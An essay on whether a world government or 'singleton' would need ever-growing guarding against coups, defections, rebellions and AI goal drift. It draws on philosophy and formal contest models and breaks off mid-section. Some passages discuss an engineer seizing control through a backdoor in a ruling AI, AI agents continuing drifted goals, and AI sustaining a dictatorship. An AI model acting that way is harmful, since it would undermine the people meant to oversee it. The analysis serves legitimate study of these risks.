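# Internal threats to a world singleton, and whether guarding against them would ever end

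## What a singleton is, and what it would mean for it to stop guarding

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. No such order has ever existed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and people who write about the long-run future now use it for outcomes as different as an elected world government and a machine that runs the planet. They have argued a good deal about whether a singleton would be good and how one might come about, but less about how it would stay in power. With no foreign enemy left, would the agency still have to protect itself from its own generals, officials, machines, heirs and subjects? If so, would the effort have to keep growing, or could it level off?

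### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gives the agency the power to "prevent any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy" and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would fall short of this if independent space colonies were within reach.

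A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human mind, would be a singleton if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Some of Bostrom's cases have no ruler. A moral code might direct its followers to favour one another, and if enough people adopted it and could check on compliance, holdouts would find it in their interest to join. Once the code had spread everywhere and steered society towards common goals, Bostrom would count the result as a singleton too. A singleton could also contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does.

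Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent internal threats, so a world government that fell to a coup was never a singleton in his sense. This settles whether a singleton can meet such threats, but leaves open what it would have to sacrifice to meet them, and whether any actual world government could reach that position and hold it. Asking those questions requires dropping the condition and using "singleton" for any world order with a single agency at the top, secure or not.

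Near the end of his note, Bostrom writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", provided that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop far enough to keep internal challenges from emerging. He does not estimate how likely that is or how much of the singleton's effort it would take.

### Why losing every rival might not end the guarding

Guarding means everything a regime does to prevent its own overthrow, including surveillance, armed force, loyalty checks, payments to supporters, and limits on what other people may do.

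Powerful actors build up weapons, money and information partly because other powerful actors do the same. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the motive in its essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025): other people want power, so anyone who holds it has to fight to keep it. A singleton would have no outside rivals, and Bostrom (2012) accepts in *The Superintelligent Will* that arms races would therefore give it no reason to develop new technology. But internal rivals can create the same motive, since a ruler whose security chief could take over still has to fight to keep power.

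In the same paper, Bostrom writes that one reason a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped is doubt about its own stability. A world government might avoid inventions that would make rebellion easier, even if they also had good uses. Avoiding them would also be a form of guarding, but it would never show up in a security budget, because the loss would be whatever good the inventions would have done.

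The case for having a singleton therefore depends partly on how far internal rivals would replace external ones. Bostrom's 2005 note counts the end of arms races among the main benefits, since arms races are expensive even when no war follows. That saving would disappear if a world government spent as much on watching its subjects as states now spend on deterring each other. A reader of *Singleton*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong about the risks and benefits of world government, made the related objection that conflicts between states would probably turn into conflicts between interest groups inside one state. Another reader replied that warring parties are generally less dangerous than warring nations and that revolutions are not very common, especially in well-designed political systems. The reply may be right about how much damage internal conflicts do, but it is a poor guide to how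 much a government would spend guarding against them, because a ruler may care much more about losing power than about the harm the struggle does to everyone else.

A singleton could face internal threats from its first day. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a school of thought on which the first actor to build superintelligent AI gains an overwhelming advantage over the rest of the world. They add that the winner might not remain stable internally. Whoever controlled the AI could override every other authority in a "snap coup", and that person might be an engineer who had planted a backdoor (a hidden means of access). Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI, roughly AI that can do the mental work people do, becomes a world government in practice. If that project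 is a private company, its chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it.

### Five internal threats

An internal threat is a danger to the singleton's rule that arises inside its own domain.

A coup is an attempt by people inside the state, usually with armed support, to remove the ruler illegally. On 11 September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, whose growing support at the polls did not protect him. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which treats the case as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover, notes that his coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44 percent six months before the coup.

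In a factional defection, part of the ruling group withdraws its support, which requires no soldiers. In July 1794 the French National Convention, in which Maximilien Robespierre had been the dominant figure, voted to arrest him, and he was guillotined the next day. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that dictators normally depend on a coalition to run the state and put down uprisings, and can lose its support. They argue that AI soldiers and officials with total loyalty to the dictator could end this dependence. They also warn that automated armies could make coups more likely, since a plotter who gets into the controls may get the army as well.

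The goals that a ruler's AI agents act on can drift, or change gradually, without anyone plotting it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio under orders to maximise profit, while news items and messages from stakeholders pushed them towards cutting emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, kept to the order almost perfectly. The researchers then had the other models take over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already steered off course. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original order. These are models from 2024 and 2025 in an artificial task, so the rates mean little for later systems. The mechanism still matters because a singleton with AI staff would depend on AI systems repeatedly taking over one another's work.

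A succession crisis is a struggle over who rules next when a ruler dies or leaves. Mao Zedong died in September 1976, and within a month his successor had arrested his widow and three of her allies. A machine ruler that never aged would avoid this threat at least until somebody wanted to replace it with a newer version.

In a rebellion, people outside the ruling group refuse to obey, with or without arms. In the autumn of 1989, East Germans marched in huge numbers while tens of thousands of others left for the West, and the ruling party gave up its monopoly of power by the end of the year. The LessWrong essay asks whether the Eastern bloc regimes would have collapsed without that exodus. Under a singleton, people would have nowhere to go, so the regime would face less pressure but would also lose a way to get rid of discontented people. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will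 make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, partly because it will leave more citizens redundant and disaffected, and partly because courts cannot try or jail a seditious AI agent.

Bostrom's examples differ in how exposed they are to these threats. A human world dictator faces all five. An elected world government expects to lose office from time to time, so it has to guard the constitution rather than the people in power. A shared moral code has no leader to arrest or heir to fight over, but it can still fail if people gradually stop believing in it.

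### Three claims that often run together

It is easy to slide from "there will always be threats" to "there will always be more guarding". Three separate claims are involved:

- Threats persist: some chance always remains that insiders will try to take over, or that the system's goals will slip.
- Guarding must continue: if the ruler stopped spending on protection, the danger would rise to a level the ruler would not accept.
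- Guarding must grow: a constant effort will not do, and the ruler has to keep adding to it.

Guarding can continue forever without growing. Crews have to repair a sea dyke every year because the sea never goes away, but they don't need to build it higher unless the sea rises. Concluding that a singleton's guarding would keep growing requires a further premise. For example, challengers' tools might improve as fast as the ruler's, the number of people and machines to watch might keep increasing, or the ruler might never be content with the present level of risk.

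Threats to a singleton might not even persist. Forethought's essay on path-dependence describes a future dictator who designs the population, most of it artificial, to endorse the regime. Such a ruler would not need to watch citizens who were certain never to rebel. But certainty would be hard to achieve, and a ruler who was merely very confident would still want to check from time to time, which is a form of guarding. For a singleton to stop guarding altogether, the risk of overthrow would have to stay low after it stopped, which is a much stronger condition than winning every contest.

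"Grow" is also ambiguous. It can refer to total guarding, which is the amount of resources used for protection, or to the guarding share, which is that amount divided by all available resources. Suppose a singleton uses 10 percent of its resources for guarding, and its resources grow by 3 percent a year while its guarding grows by 1 percent. After a century, the guarding share would have fallen to about 1.4 percent, but total guarding would be 2.7 times what it was, and the singleton's subjects would have seen more surveillance in each generation.

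Guarding lowers the hazard, the probability that the regime falls in a given year if it has survived until then. Each addition presumably lowers it by less than the one before. A sensible ruler stops adding guards when the next small reduction in the hazard is worth no more than what the same resources could do elsewhere. Guarding saturates, or levels off, if this stopping point stays the same as the singleton gets richer.

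Diminishing returns do not guarantee that a singleton would stop guarding. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small region, such as its home planet. It would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the universe, because it could turn them into ever stronger defences, and self-copying probes would let it gather them with less and less effort. He argues that the build-up of safeguards might therefore well continue indefinitely, even under steeply declining returns. The argument looks sound for walls and backup systems, which cannot conspire. It is weaker for guards with goals of their own, because any extra guard may also be a plotter, which would give a ruler reason to stop adding guards even if adding them took no effort.

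Even with a constant risk of ending of only 0.1 percent a year, a regime has just a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and about 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. Anything like Bostrom's perpetual stability requires the annual risk to keep falling towards zero. Much of the dispute is over whether that would take more guarding or only better technology for the same effort.

### Evidence about something that has never existed

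Nobody can observe a singleton, so all the evidence is indirect. Philosophers have asked whether a ruler without equals could ever feel secure, and many have feared that world government could lead to tyranny. Their arguments can expose a hidden premise, but they don't estimate quantities. Formal models are better for that because they use stated assumptions about what rulers and guards want to derive how much guarding a ruler would choose, though the results are only as good as the assumptions. *Singleton* also warns that simple political models often identify a resting point without showing how long it would take to reach, and that technology may change the conditions first.

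The same essay proposes several historical comparisons: Tokugawa Japan, some periods of Chinese history, and the heart of the Roman Empire when its citizens believed that nothing outside was worth worrying about. It says that none of them fits well and that there has been no large, isolated, recent democracy to study. Statistics on coups, revolts and successions cover many more rulers, enough to show how often each threat comes true. But nearly all of those rulers had neighbours who could shelter exiles, pay plotters or send troops to rescue a friendly regime, so it is unclear whether the figures overstate or understate the danger to a singleton.

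Present-day surveillance states show how close monitoring affects dissent and what it costs, though these too are countries with borders and rivals. Experiments on AI agents test the kind of machine that might one day do the guarding, but they use today's models in situations that researchers have made up. Engineering estimates bear most directly on saturation, because they address whether a fixed stock of hardware and checking procedures could hold a regime's goals steady for a very long time. They also depend the most on technology that nobody has built yet.

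## Philosophical arguments about whether a world ruler could feel secure

Whether a world ruler could relax depends largely on who can hurt a ruler. If only equals can, a ruler without equals is safe. If much weaker people can too, conquering the world removes the danger from equals but not the danger from everyone else.

### Hobbes on why people want more power

A famous reason for thinking that nobody ever has enough power comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651). He thinks that everyone has a "restless desire of power after power" and loses it only by dying. Greed is only part of his explanation. The main argument runs:

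1. People want to go on enjoying what they have, and not just today.
2. They cannot be sure of keeping it unless they acquire more power.
3. So they keep seeking power, even when a moderate amount would content them.

Hobbes's argument that people always seek more power depends on the claim that they cannot keep what they have without getting more. That is true when their neighbours are also getting more, but a sovereign of the whole Earth has no neighbours. Hobbes also seems to think that rulers can finish securing their power. He writes that kings secure it at home by laws and abroad by wars, and "when that is done" they start wanting something else, such as fame, ease or praise for skill in some art. On this reading, a world sovereign would no longer have a reason to accumulate power.

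In his discussion of natural equality in *Leviathan*, Hobbes observes that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. A human world ruler would still rely on other people to cook their food and guard their door while they slept, and so would have many equals in this sense. A machine ruler might have none, unless some much less capable person held its passwords or could get at its hardware.

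In his chapter on what weakens a commonwealth, Hobbes argues that if people reasoned properly they could at least secure their states against "internall diseases", and he blames the builders when a state collapses from within. Some of the diseases he lists need no foreign enemy, such as a general whom the army loves, as it loved Julius Caesar, or a city big enough to raise its own army. Others involve foreign support or example. The Pope backed Thomas Becket against Henry II, and the French backed the barons against King John. Hobbes also thought that many Englishmen welcomed their own civil war because they had watched the Low Countries change their government and grow rich. A world sovereign would face no foreign influences of this kind, but a popular general or a powerful city could still threaten it.

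So Hobbes supports the claim that threats persist. His remedy is a well-designed constitution, which needs upkeep but has no obvious need to grow. In the same chapter, he argues that anyone who sets a judge above the sovereign has made a new sovereign, that a third is then needed to punish the second, and so on without end. Hobbes aimed this argument at people who wanted to bind kings by law, but a ruler who appoints watchers to watch the guards faces the same regress. Hobbes ends it by leaving one person at the top unwatched, but this is of limited use to that person, who cannot personally watch everyone else.

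### Kant and Rawls on governing too much

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a world of separate states, even with its wars, is better than a merger under one power. He argued that laws weaken as a government gains territory. A universal monarchy has the most territory possible, so its laws would be the weakest. It would become a "soulless despotism", stifle the seeds of good and then fall into anarchy.

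John Rawls, the American political philosopher, adapted Kant's view in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argued that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom. Rawls's despotism might last indefinitely, which would mean that some level of control works. Kant's eventually collapses into anarchy, so no level of control it could sustain is enough.

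Kant offers no argument for his premise about territory. It was plausible in 1795, when orders travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, but it is much less plausible now that they can cross the world in under a second. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, raises a better version of the worry, based on diversity, in an essay against world government. It argues that the world is so much more varied than any one country that almost any major policy would badly harm some group. Faster communication would not change that. A federal constitution might, by leaving most policies to the regions, but the institute doubts that federal limits would last, because central governments tend to gain powers in each crisis. The argument shows that a world government would keep producing aggrieved minorities, but not that they could unite against it, which might be hard for groups with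 different languages and religions.

Kant also makes an argument that counts against his own conclusion. A few paragraphs earlier in the *First Supplement*, he says that setting up a state is a soluble problem even for a "race of devils", provided they are intelligent. Each devil wants laws for everyone else and an exemption for himself. A good constitution sets these wishes against each other, so that the devils behave in public as if they had no such wishes. Nobody has to reform them, and the restraint comes mostly from their own rivalry and only partly from a growing police force. If this could work for a country, the only reason in Kant's text why it could not work for a planet is the doubtful premise about territory. It would not help a dictator, though, because he is exempt from the laws that bind everyone else.

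Kant also writes that even a people with no internal quarrels would have to form a state and submit to its laws, because a neighbouring people presses on it. This counts against a singleton's security, since a world government would have no neighbours to exert that pressure.

### Caplan on a world without examples

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world dictatorship could be unusually durable. His chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), deals with totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of life and remake people to fit an ideology. His argument has four steps:

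1. When foreign armies did not destroy them, these regimes ended because new leaders would no longer pay the price of keeping them going.
2. The new leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.
3. A regime with rivals cannot hide this from its elite for long. If it cuts off contact, it stops learning from abroad and falls behind.
4. A world government would have no freer countries to hide and no rivals to fall behind, so a totalitarian one could last far longer than any regime of the twentieth century.

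Caplan therefore considers succession the key to a regime's longevity. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, but Nikita Khrushchev then released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping dismantled much of Mao's system. Both regimes were very secure while millions starved and began to reform when conditions were comparatively good, so Caplan argues that poor results don't explain the timing of the reforms. He thinks the Soviet leadership could have avoided the country's collapse by considering only hardliners in 1985, when it chose Mikhail Gorbachev as leader.

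Caplan's account implies that a ruler may need little ordinary guarding to stay in power. He says that totalitarian regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power, and used most of it to change how people behaved. After Stalin, the Soviet state could keep the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Better surveillance would add little, because the main danger came from closet sceptics inside the party who gave nobody a reason to suspect them. Caplan worries more about technologies that would reduce the danger from a ruler's successors, either by screening them with brain scans or genetic tests or by extending rulers' lives so that successions are rare. He adds that a world regime could safely stagnate, and that "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one against only the changes that threaten the regime.

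Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government arises within a thousand years, and then lasts at least another thousand, at 5 percent. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if only one country remains. He says these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference between the last two shows how much his case depends on whether there is an outside world. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, puts the risk of long-lasting totalitarianism at under 1 percent over roughly the next century. It gives a ruler who has the technical means and makes the attempt a 5 percent chance of succeeding. Its overview also describes a way round the problem of succession that Caplan's chapter leaves out, which is for an AI system to keep pursuing the dictator's goals after the dictator dies.

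Caplan has very few cases, and he admits that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc basically counts as one. His claim that Hitler faced no serious internal opposition is hard to reconcile with the bomb that German officers set off beside him in July 1944, although Germany was losing the war by then. He calls Khrushchev's break with Stalinism perhaps unforeseeable. This suggests that a leader can change course without anyone seeing it coming, and perhaps without much exposure to foreign prosperity.

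Hobbes blamed unrest on the example of neighbouring countries, and also on the Greek and Roman historians. He complained that young men who read them learned to admire popular government and to think it lawful to kill a king. A world regime would inherit all existing libraries. It could destroy or alter the books, but it would have to keep doing so.

Caplan's own later remarks weaken the case further. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 2*, he says that Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* "grossly underrated" factional conflict inside the ruling party, which he would expect to destabilise most totalitarian regimes. Such conflict can start without a foreign example. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, he also argues that these regimes stay in power by making their subjects fear vicious external enemies,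 but a singleton would have to invent such enemies.

Caplan's argument is good evidence that a singleton would be less threatened by a loss of conviction among its own elite. A singleton would also not face the foreign support for rebels that Hobbes described. Whether its total risk would be lower depends on how much the fear of outsiders had held the elite together, and Caplan's chapter provides no way to measure that.

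The Cato Institute essay repeats Caplan's argument and adds a calculation. It imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance each year of turning into a dictatorship, and puts the chance that this happens within a century at 37 percent. The correct figure is 63 percent, because 37 percent is the chance that the democracy survives. The correction strengthens the essay's warning about democracies, but a dictatorship with a 1 percent chance each year of falling would also have only a 37 percent chance of lasting the century.

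### Would secure power make a ruler relax?

Seth Herd makes a more hopeful argument in the LessWrong post *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), which considers one person in sole control of an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI). Herd expects such a ruler to start out fairly decent and get better, whereas most people expect a monster.

Herd writes that "secure power probably purifies" people rather than corrupting them. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that the powerful are only modestly worse than average but have behaved badly because of their circumstances. Most monarchs risked torture and death, for themselves and their families, if they lost power. They also competed for wealth, and frightened advisers lied to them. For example, one Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev to triple meat production, then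 slaughtered so many animals that output was crippled for years. Herd argues that an ASI would remove all three pressures by making its owner safe, unimaginably rich and honestly advised. The owner could then make everyone else wealthy at almost no personal cost, and would have centuries to think things over.

Herd gives 90 to 99 percent odds of good to very good outcomes if one powerful person gains control of ASI and keeps it for as long as they want. For the people most likely to end up in control, the essay puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 percent. It also stresses how uncertain all this is and describes a single ruler as at most the best of several bad options. The historical support is thin. The longest example is the treatment of serfs in imperial Russia, and Herd reports learning everything about that period from two AI models.

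The essay grew out of a debate with a LessWrong user called cousin_it. Herd and cousin_it exchanged private drafts for about ten rounds over a month, then published their final statements as *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026). Cousin_it thinks that how badly rulers treat people depends mostly on how much more power they have than those people. King Leopold II of Belgium, for example, was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. The comparison is useful because the man and most of his circumstances were the same in both cases, and only his power over the people differed. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, whereas the owner of an ASI would need nothing from anyone. Cousin_it replies that the early United States did not need the Native Americans either, and that a ruler who can create new favourite creatures has no particular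 reason to keep the existing ones. Cousin_it also doesn't expect the ruler to get honest advice, because rulers have always wanted yes-men and would choose an AI that agreed with them.

A reader of Herd's essay summed it up as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader argued that people who hurt others whenever they profit from it or enjoy it are evil, and that removing one motive will not change them. Herd replied that a little more empathy than sadism would be enough once generosity requires no sacrifice.

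Much of this debate is about whether a world ruler would be kind, but even a kind ruler may need guards. Herd's argument assumes the ruler is already safe. This is clearest in the probabilities, which apply to someone who keeps power for as long as they want, and Herd says outright that such an autocrat would not fear rebellion. Later, Herd treats the tyrant's ability to suppress a revolt as settled and says the question is how much force this would take. That is a fair assumption for studying how security affects a person's character, but it cannot also be evidence that a world ruler would be secure.

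Herd's view also conflicts with Caplan's reading of Soviet history. In a 2010 Econlib post, Caplan writes that the Soviet regime was most stable when its elite behaved worst, and fell because Gorbachev's generation were "wimps". If that is right, a ruler who feels safe and grows gentler may stop being safe. Hobbes likewise listed the "Lethargy of Ease" among the diseases of a state. Herd and Caplan can both be right only if the ruler's safety no longer depends on the ruler's temper, for instance because loyal machines keep up the guard even if the ruler grows gentle. Guarding would then continue even though the ruler had stopped thinking about it.

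### Being safe without knowing it

Suppose a world ruler is safe because nobody is plotting and nobody will. The ruler could relax only after learning this, which would be hard. A year with no sign of a plot is expected if there is no plot, but also if there is a careful plot that isn't ready.

Years without any sign of a plot would reassure a ruler only slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that the ruler starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the guards are hiding a plot, and that any such plot would have a 5 percent chance of being discovered each year. After twenty years with no discovery, the suspicion would fall only to about 4 percent. If the plotters could hide perfectly until they struck, it would still be 10 percent. Each new guard or software update would also add some doubt.

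Herd's ruler relies on the same ASI to guard the palace and to report on the world. Asking the ASI does not solve the problem, because a disloyal system would give the same reassuring answer as a loyal one. The ruler could have a second system check the first, but the second would then need checking too, which is Hobbes's regress.

A ruler may also stay afraid after the threats are gone. One commenter pointed out that many people today are almost completely safe physically but are still anxious, especially about what others think of them. A dictator with the same worry might want to control the culture to stay admired. Herd accepts that the need for approval would remain, but thinks it is far milder than the fear of torture and would mostly push the ruler to produce good results. Even if so, a ruler who manages opinion out of vanity would build much of the same apparatus as one who does it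 out of fear.

Lasting doubt of this kind gives a ruler a reason to keep guarding, since someone who cares about power above almost everything will run checks as readily at a 4 percent suspicion as at 10 percent. The ruler would have reason to expand the checks only if the doubt increased, and Herd's essay describes how it might. Arguing against giving everyone powerful AI, Herd says that preventing disaster would take something like total surveillance, and that the monitoring would have to become finer as computing and manufacturing fit into smaller and more scattered sites. A single ruler whose subjects kept inventing things would face the same trend. Caplan's stagnant world state suggests one way out. If the regime could freeze technology, the sites would stop shrinking and the monitoring could level off, though the ruler would then have to enforce the freeze.

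## Formal models of how much guarding a ruler needs

How much guarding a ruler needs depends on how long the ruler wants the regime to last and how much safety each extra guard adds. Formal models can show which assumptions about these two factors would make guarding level off or keep growing. Nobody designed these models for a world government, and most describe a dictator who faces a single challenger, general or adviser. Applying them to a world government therefore requires checking how each model's results change when there are no foreign enemies.

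### How low the risk would have to go

A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has even odds of falling within 69 years. To have even odds of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly chance of about 0.00007 percent, or one in 1.4 million. The chance would not have to keep shrinking after that. A ruler satisfied with those odds could work out how much guarding reduces the yearly chance to that level and, if the threats stayed the same, never add more.

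A regime has a real chance of lasting for ever only if its yearly hazards, meaning its chances of falling in each year, add up to a finite number. This is because its chance of surviving every future year is the product of its chances of surviving each one. A hazard that keeps shrinking may still be too high. If it is 1 in 100 in the first year, 1 in 101 in the second, 1 in 102 in the third and so on, the sum is infinite and the regime is certain to fall eventually. Its chance of surviving is about 10 percent after 900 years and 1 percent after 9,900. If the hazard instead falls as 100/100², 100/101², 100/102² and so on, it reaches 1 in 10,000 after 900 years and 1 in a million after 9,900. These hazards add up to about 1, which gives the regime a 37 percent chance of never falling.

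How much guarding the ruler needs to stay on this faster path depends on how the hazard responds to spending. Suppose ten units of guarding produce the starting hazard of 1 percent, and each further unit halves the hazard. The ruler would then need about 17 units after 900 years, 23 after 9,900 and 37 after a million. Guarding would grow only with the logarithm of time, so in almost any growing economy the share of resources spent on it would shrink towards zero.

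If the hazard is inversely proportional to guarding, halving the hazard takes twice as much guarding. The ruler would then need 1,000 units of guarding after 900 years, 100,000 after 9,900 years and a billion after a million years. Guarding would have to grow faster than linearly, because a ruler who added the same amount every year would still be certain to fall eventually.

An economy growing by 3 percent a year would become a hundred million times larger in about 620 years, so it could pay for either path for a while. But ten thousand years of such growth would multiply output by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth has to stop at some point. After that, a fixed budget could keep the risk extremely low for a very long time if each extra unit of spending halves the hazard, but if halving the hazard means doubling the budget, the ruler would soon run out of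 resources.

The gentler curve fits a series of independent barriers. If a plot has to get past ten checks and each check catches half of the plots that reach it, about one plot in a thousand succeeds, and an eleventh check halves that again. The curve no longer fits when the barriers share a weakness, such as a flaw in software that all of them run or an official who can switch them all off. Adding more barriers of the same kind doesn't remove that weakness, so the hazard can't fall below a floor. With a floor of 0.01 percent a year, a regime has even odds of falling within about 6,900 years however much it spends. The case for a guarding budget that levels off therefore depends more on whether the ruler can find safeguards that fail independently than on the size of the budget.

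### A contest between a ruler and a challenger

Those curves describe a danger that doesn't react to what the ruler does, but a challenger can react. Economists often describe such struggles with a model Gordon Tullock popularized, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

Suppose that a ruler and a challenger compete for a prize worth V, which covers everything that comes with power. The ruler spends x on guarding, the challenger puts in effort y, and the ruler stays in power with probability x/(x + y). A unit of effort costs the ruler 1 and the challenger c. Each side adds effort until the next unit would bring in no more than it costs. For the ruler this means Vy/(x + y)² = 1, and for the challenger Vx/(x + y)² = c. Dividing one equation by the other gives x = cy, and putting that back in gives the ruler's spending:

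x = cV/(1 + c)²

When effort costs both sides the same, each spends V/4. A regime that becomes twice as rich then spends twice as much on guarding, which is the same share of its wealth as before. When the challenger's effort costs 100 times as much as the ruler's, the ruler spends only about 1 percent of V.

| Challenger's cost per unit of effort (ruler's = 1) | Ruler's spending, share of the prize | Challenger's chance of winning | Contests until the ruler has even odds of having fallen (approximate) |
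|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 9.1% | 7 |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.99% | 70 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 690 |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows what c would be for a world government. In the model, low spending on guarding doesn't guarantee lasting security. A ruler with a hundredfold advantage spends little but still loses one contest in 101. If a challenger came forward every year, that regime would be no safer than the one with a 1 percent hazard. To have a 50 percent chance of surviving a million yearly contests, a ruler would need an advantage of about 1.4 million to one. A ruler may also spend little because winning is nearly hopeless. If the challenger's effort cost a hundredth of the ruler's, the ruler would again spend about 1 percent of V, but would lose 99 times out of 100.

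The calculation above assumes that both sides choose their effort at the same moment. A ruler who visibly posts guards beforehand does much better. Once x is in place, the challenger's first bit of effort brings in V/x per unit and costs c, so attacking stops being worthwhile when x reaches V/c. At c = 100 this is 1 percent of V, hardly more than before, but the risk falls from about 1 percent to zero. Guarding would have to continue for as long as the regime did, even though nobody ever attacked. This is a good case for saturation, but it holds only if challengers can see how strong the guards are and judge their own chances correctly, and a fanatic or someone with a secret weapon would attack anyway.

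More challengers do not necessarily require more guarding. If any number of them compete for the same prize at once, and each faces 100 times the ruler's cost for the same effort, the ruler never spends more than 0.99 percent of V, because the challengers also reduce one another's chances of winning. But if they come one after another, the ruler risks losing each time. The result also depends on how strongly effort affects the odds of winning. If the odds equaled the ratio of the square roots of the two sides' efforts, a ruler with the same hundredfold cost advantage would spend about 4 percent of V and lose one contest in eleven.

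In the formula, total guarding grows with V unless c grows too. If the ruler's advantage grew as fast as the regime's wealth, total guarding would stay about the same and the guarding share would fall. If challengers caught up, the share would rise towards a quarter. V also measures what power is worth to the people competing for it, which may far exceed what the economy can produce. A ruler who valued power at 100 times all the resources in the world would spend 98 percent of them on guarding, even with a hundredfold advantage.

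### When the guards are the danger

A ruler has to hire guards, but guards strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to remove one. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. The usual view is that a ruler with more enemies needs a stronger army and so runs a greater risk of a coup. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this view leaves out what happens to a general after a successful coup.

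In this model, the ruler chooses a general and supplies an army. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup, which is more likely to succeed the stronger the army is compared with the ruler's own defences. Whoever is then in charge faces a threat from outside the government. A loyal general who survives it keeps a comfortable position under the ruler. A general who has seized power gains more by surviving the same threat, but has already suffered the losses of the coup. A grave threat makes survival less likely in both cases without reducing those losses, so it can leave the general too little to gain from disloyalty.

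McMahon and Slantchev derive a formula for the strongest army that will stay loyal. With the values they use in their graphs, and counting the ruler's own defences as 1, an army facing a threat of size 4 stays loyal up to a strength of 4.5. The ruler would want a strength of only 4, so the general gets everything needed to defend the state. Against a threat of size 1, the ruler would want an army of strength 3 but has to stop at 2.2 to avoid a coup. Setting the threat to zero in the formula lowers the limit to 1.2.

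Although this seems to make a singleton's guards more dangerous, since no enemy would hold them back, a ruler with no enemies would have little use for a general. In the model, a ruler without a general who faces a threat of size T spends √T − T on defence. This spending falls more slowly than the threat, from 0.09 for a threat of 0.01 to about 0.01 for a threat of 0.0001, but it reaches zero when the threat is gone. McMahon and Slantchev set aside the case of a vanishing threat as irrelevant to armies and assume from then on that the threat is never negligible.

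The model also counts any threat from outside the government as external, including a domestic uprising. A singleton would remove only the foreign threats, so external threats would fall to zero only if its subjects also never rebelled. The model takes the ruler's own defences as given, which leaves out the cost of paying the palace guard and the work of watching it.

In the model, no coup happens if the ruler knows how serious the threat is, because the ruler can always keep the army small enough. Coups can happen when only the general knows whether the threat is large or small. A ruler who is fairly sure the threat is small provides a small army, which stays loyal but cannot cope if the threat turns out to be large. A ruler who is fairly sure it is large provides a bigger army, which the general uses to take over if the threat is in fact small.

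McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups should be most likely in peacetime, and more so the longer the peace lasts, because rulers and generals then have only hypothetical wars to disagree about. A singleton would have permanent peace, but this reasoning would not apply to it, because with no foreign states left there would be no foreign wars to disagree about, even hypothetical ones. The ruler and the security service could still disagree about the danger from the population, and the service would usually know more about it. The service would also have a reason to exaggerate the danger, since a frightened ruler would give it a larger budget. Guarding could then keep growing even if the threat did not.

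*Autocratic Stability in the Shadow of Foreign Threats* (Di Lonardo, Sun and Tyson 2020) presents a model in which a foreign threat makes an autocrat more likely to keep power. If the foreign power and the domestic opposition want similar things, outside pressure compels the autocrat to strengthen security at home. If they want different things, the prospect of foreign intervention after a revolt can deter the opposition. A singleton would lose both effects, so its ruler might spend less on guarding and still face more danger, accepting the extra risk because removing it would not be worth the expense.

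The transition to a singleton could itself be dangerous. McMahon and Slantchev discuss an earlier model by Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, in which soldiers overthrow a new democracy because it no longer needs them for repression and cannot credibly promise to keep paying them. Armies that had just helped to unify the world would be in a similar position. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that soldiers would have this motive for a coup, since a government cannot disband an army overnight and has good reason to keep paying it while it can still stage one. If they are right, a coup is less likely, but a singleton might go on paying for armies long after it had no enemies left.

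### How much the ruler needs the army

Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, studies armies that rulers keep to use against their own people. Police and security agencies handle everyday repression in most dictatorships, but they lack the numbers and equipment to put down a crowd of several tens of thousands. Soldiers can, and if the ruler needs them often enough, they can demand a great deal in return.

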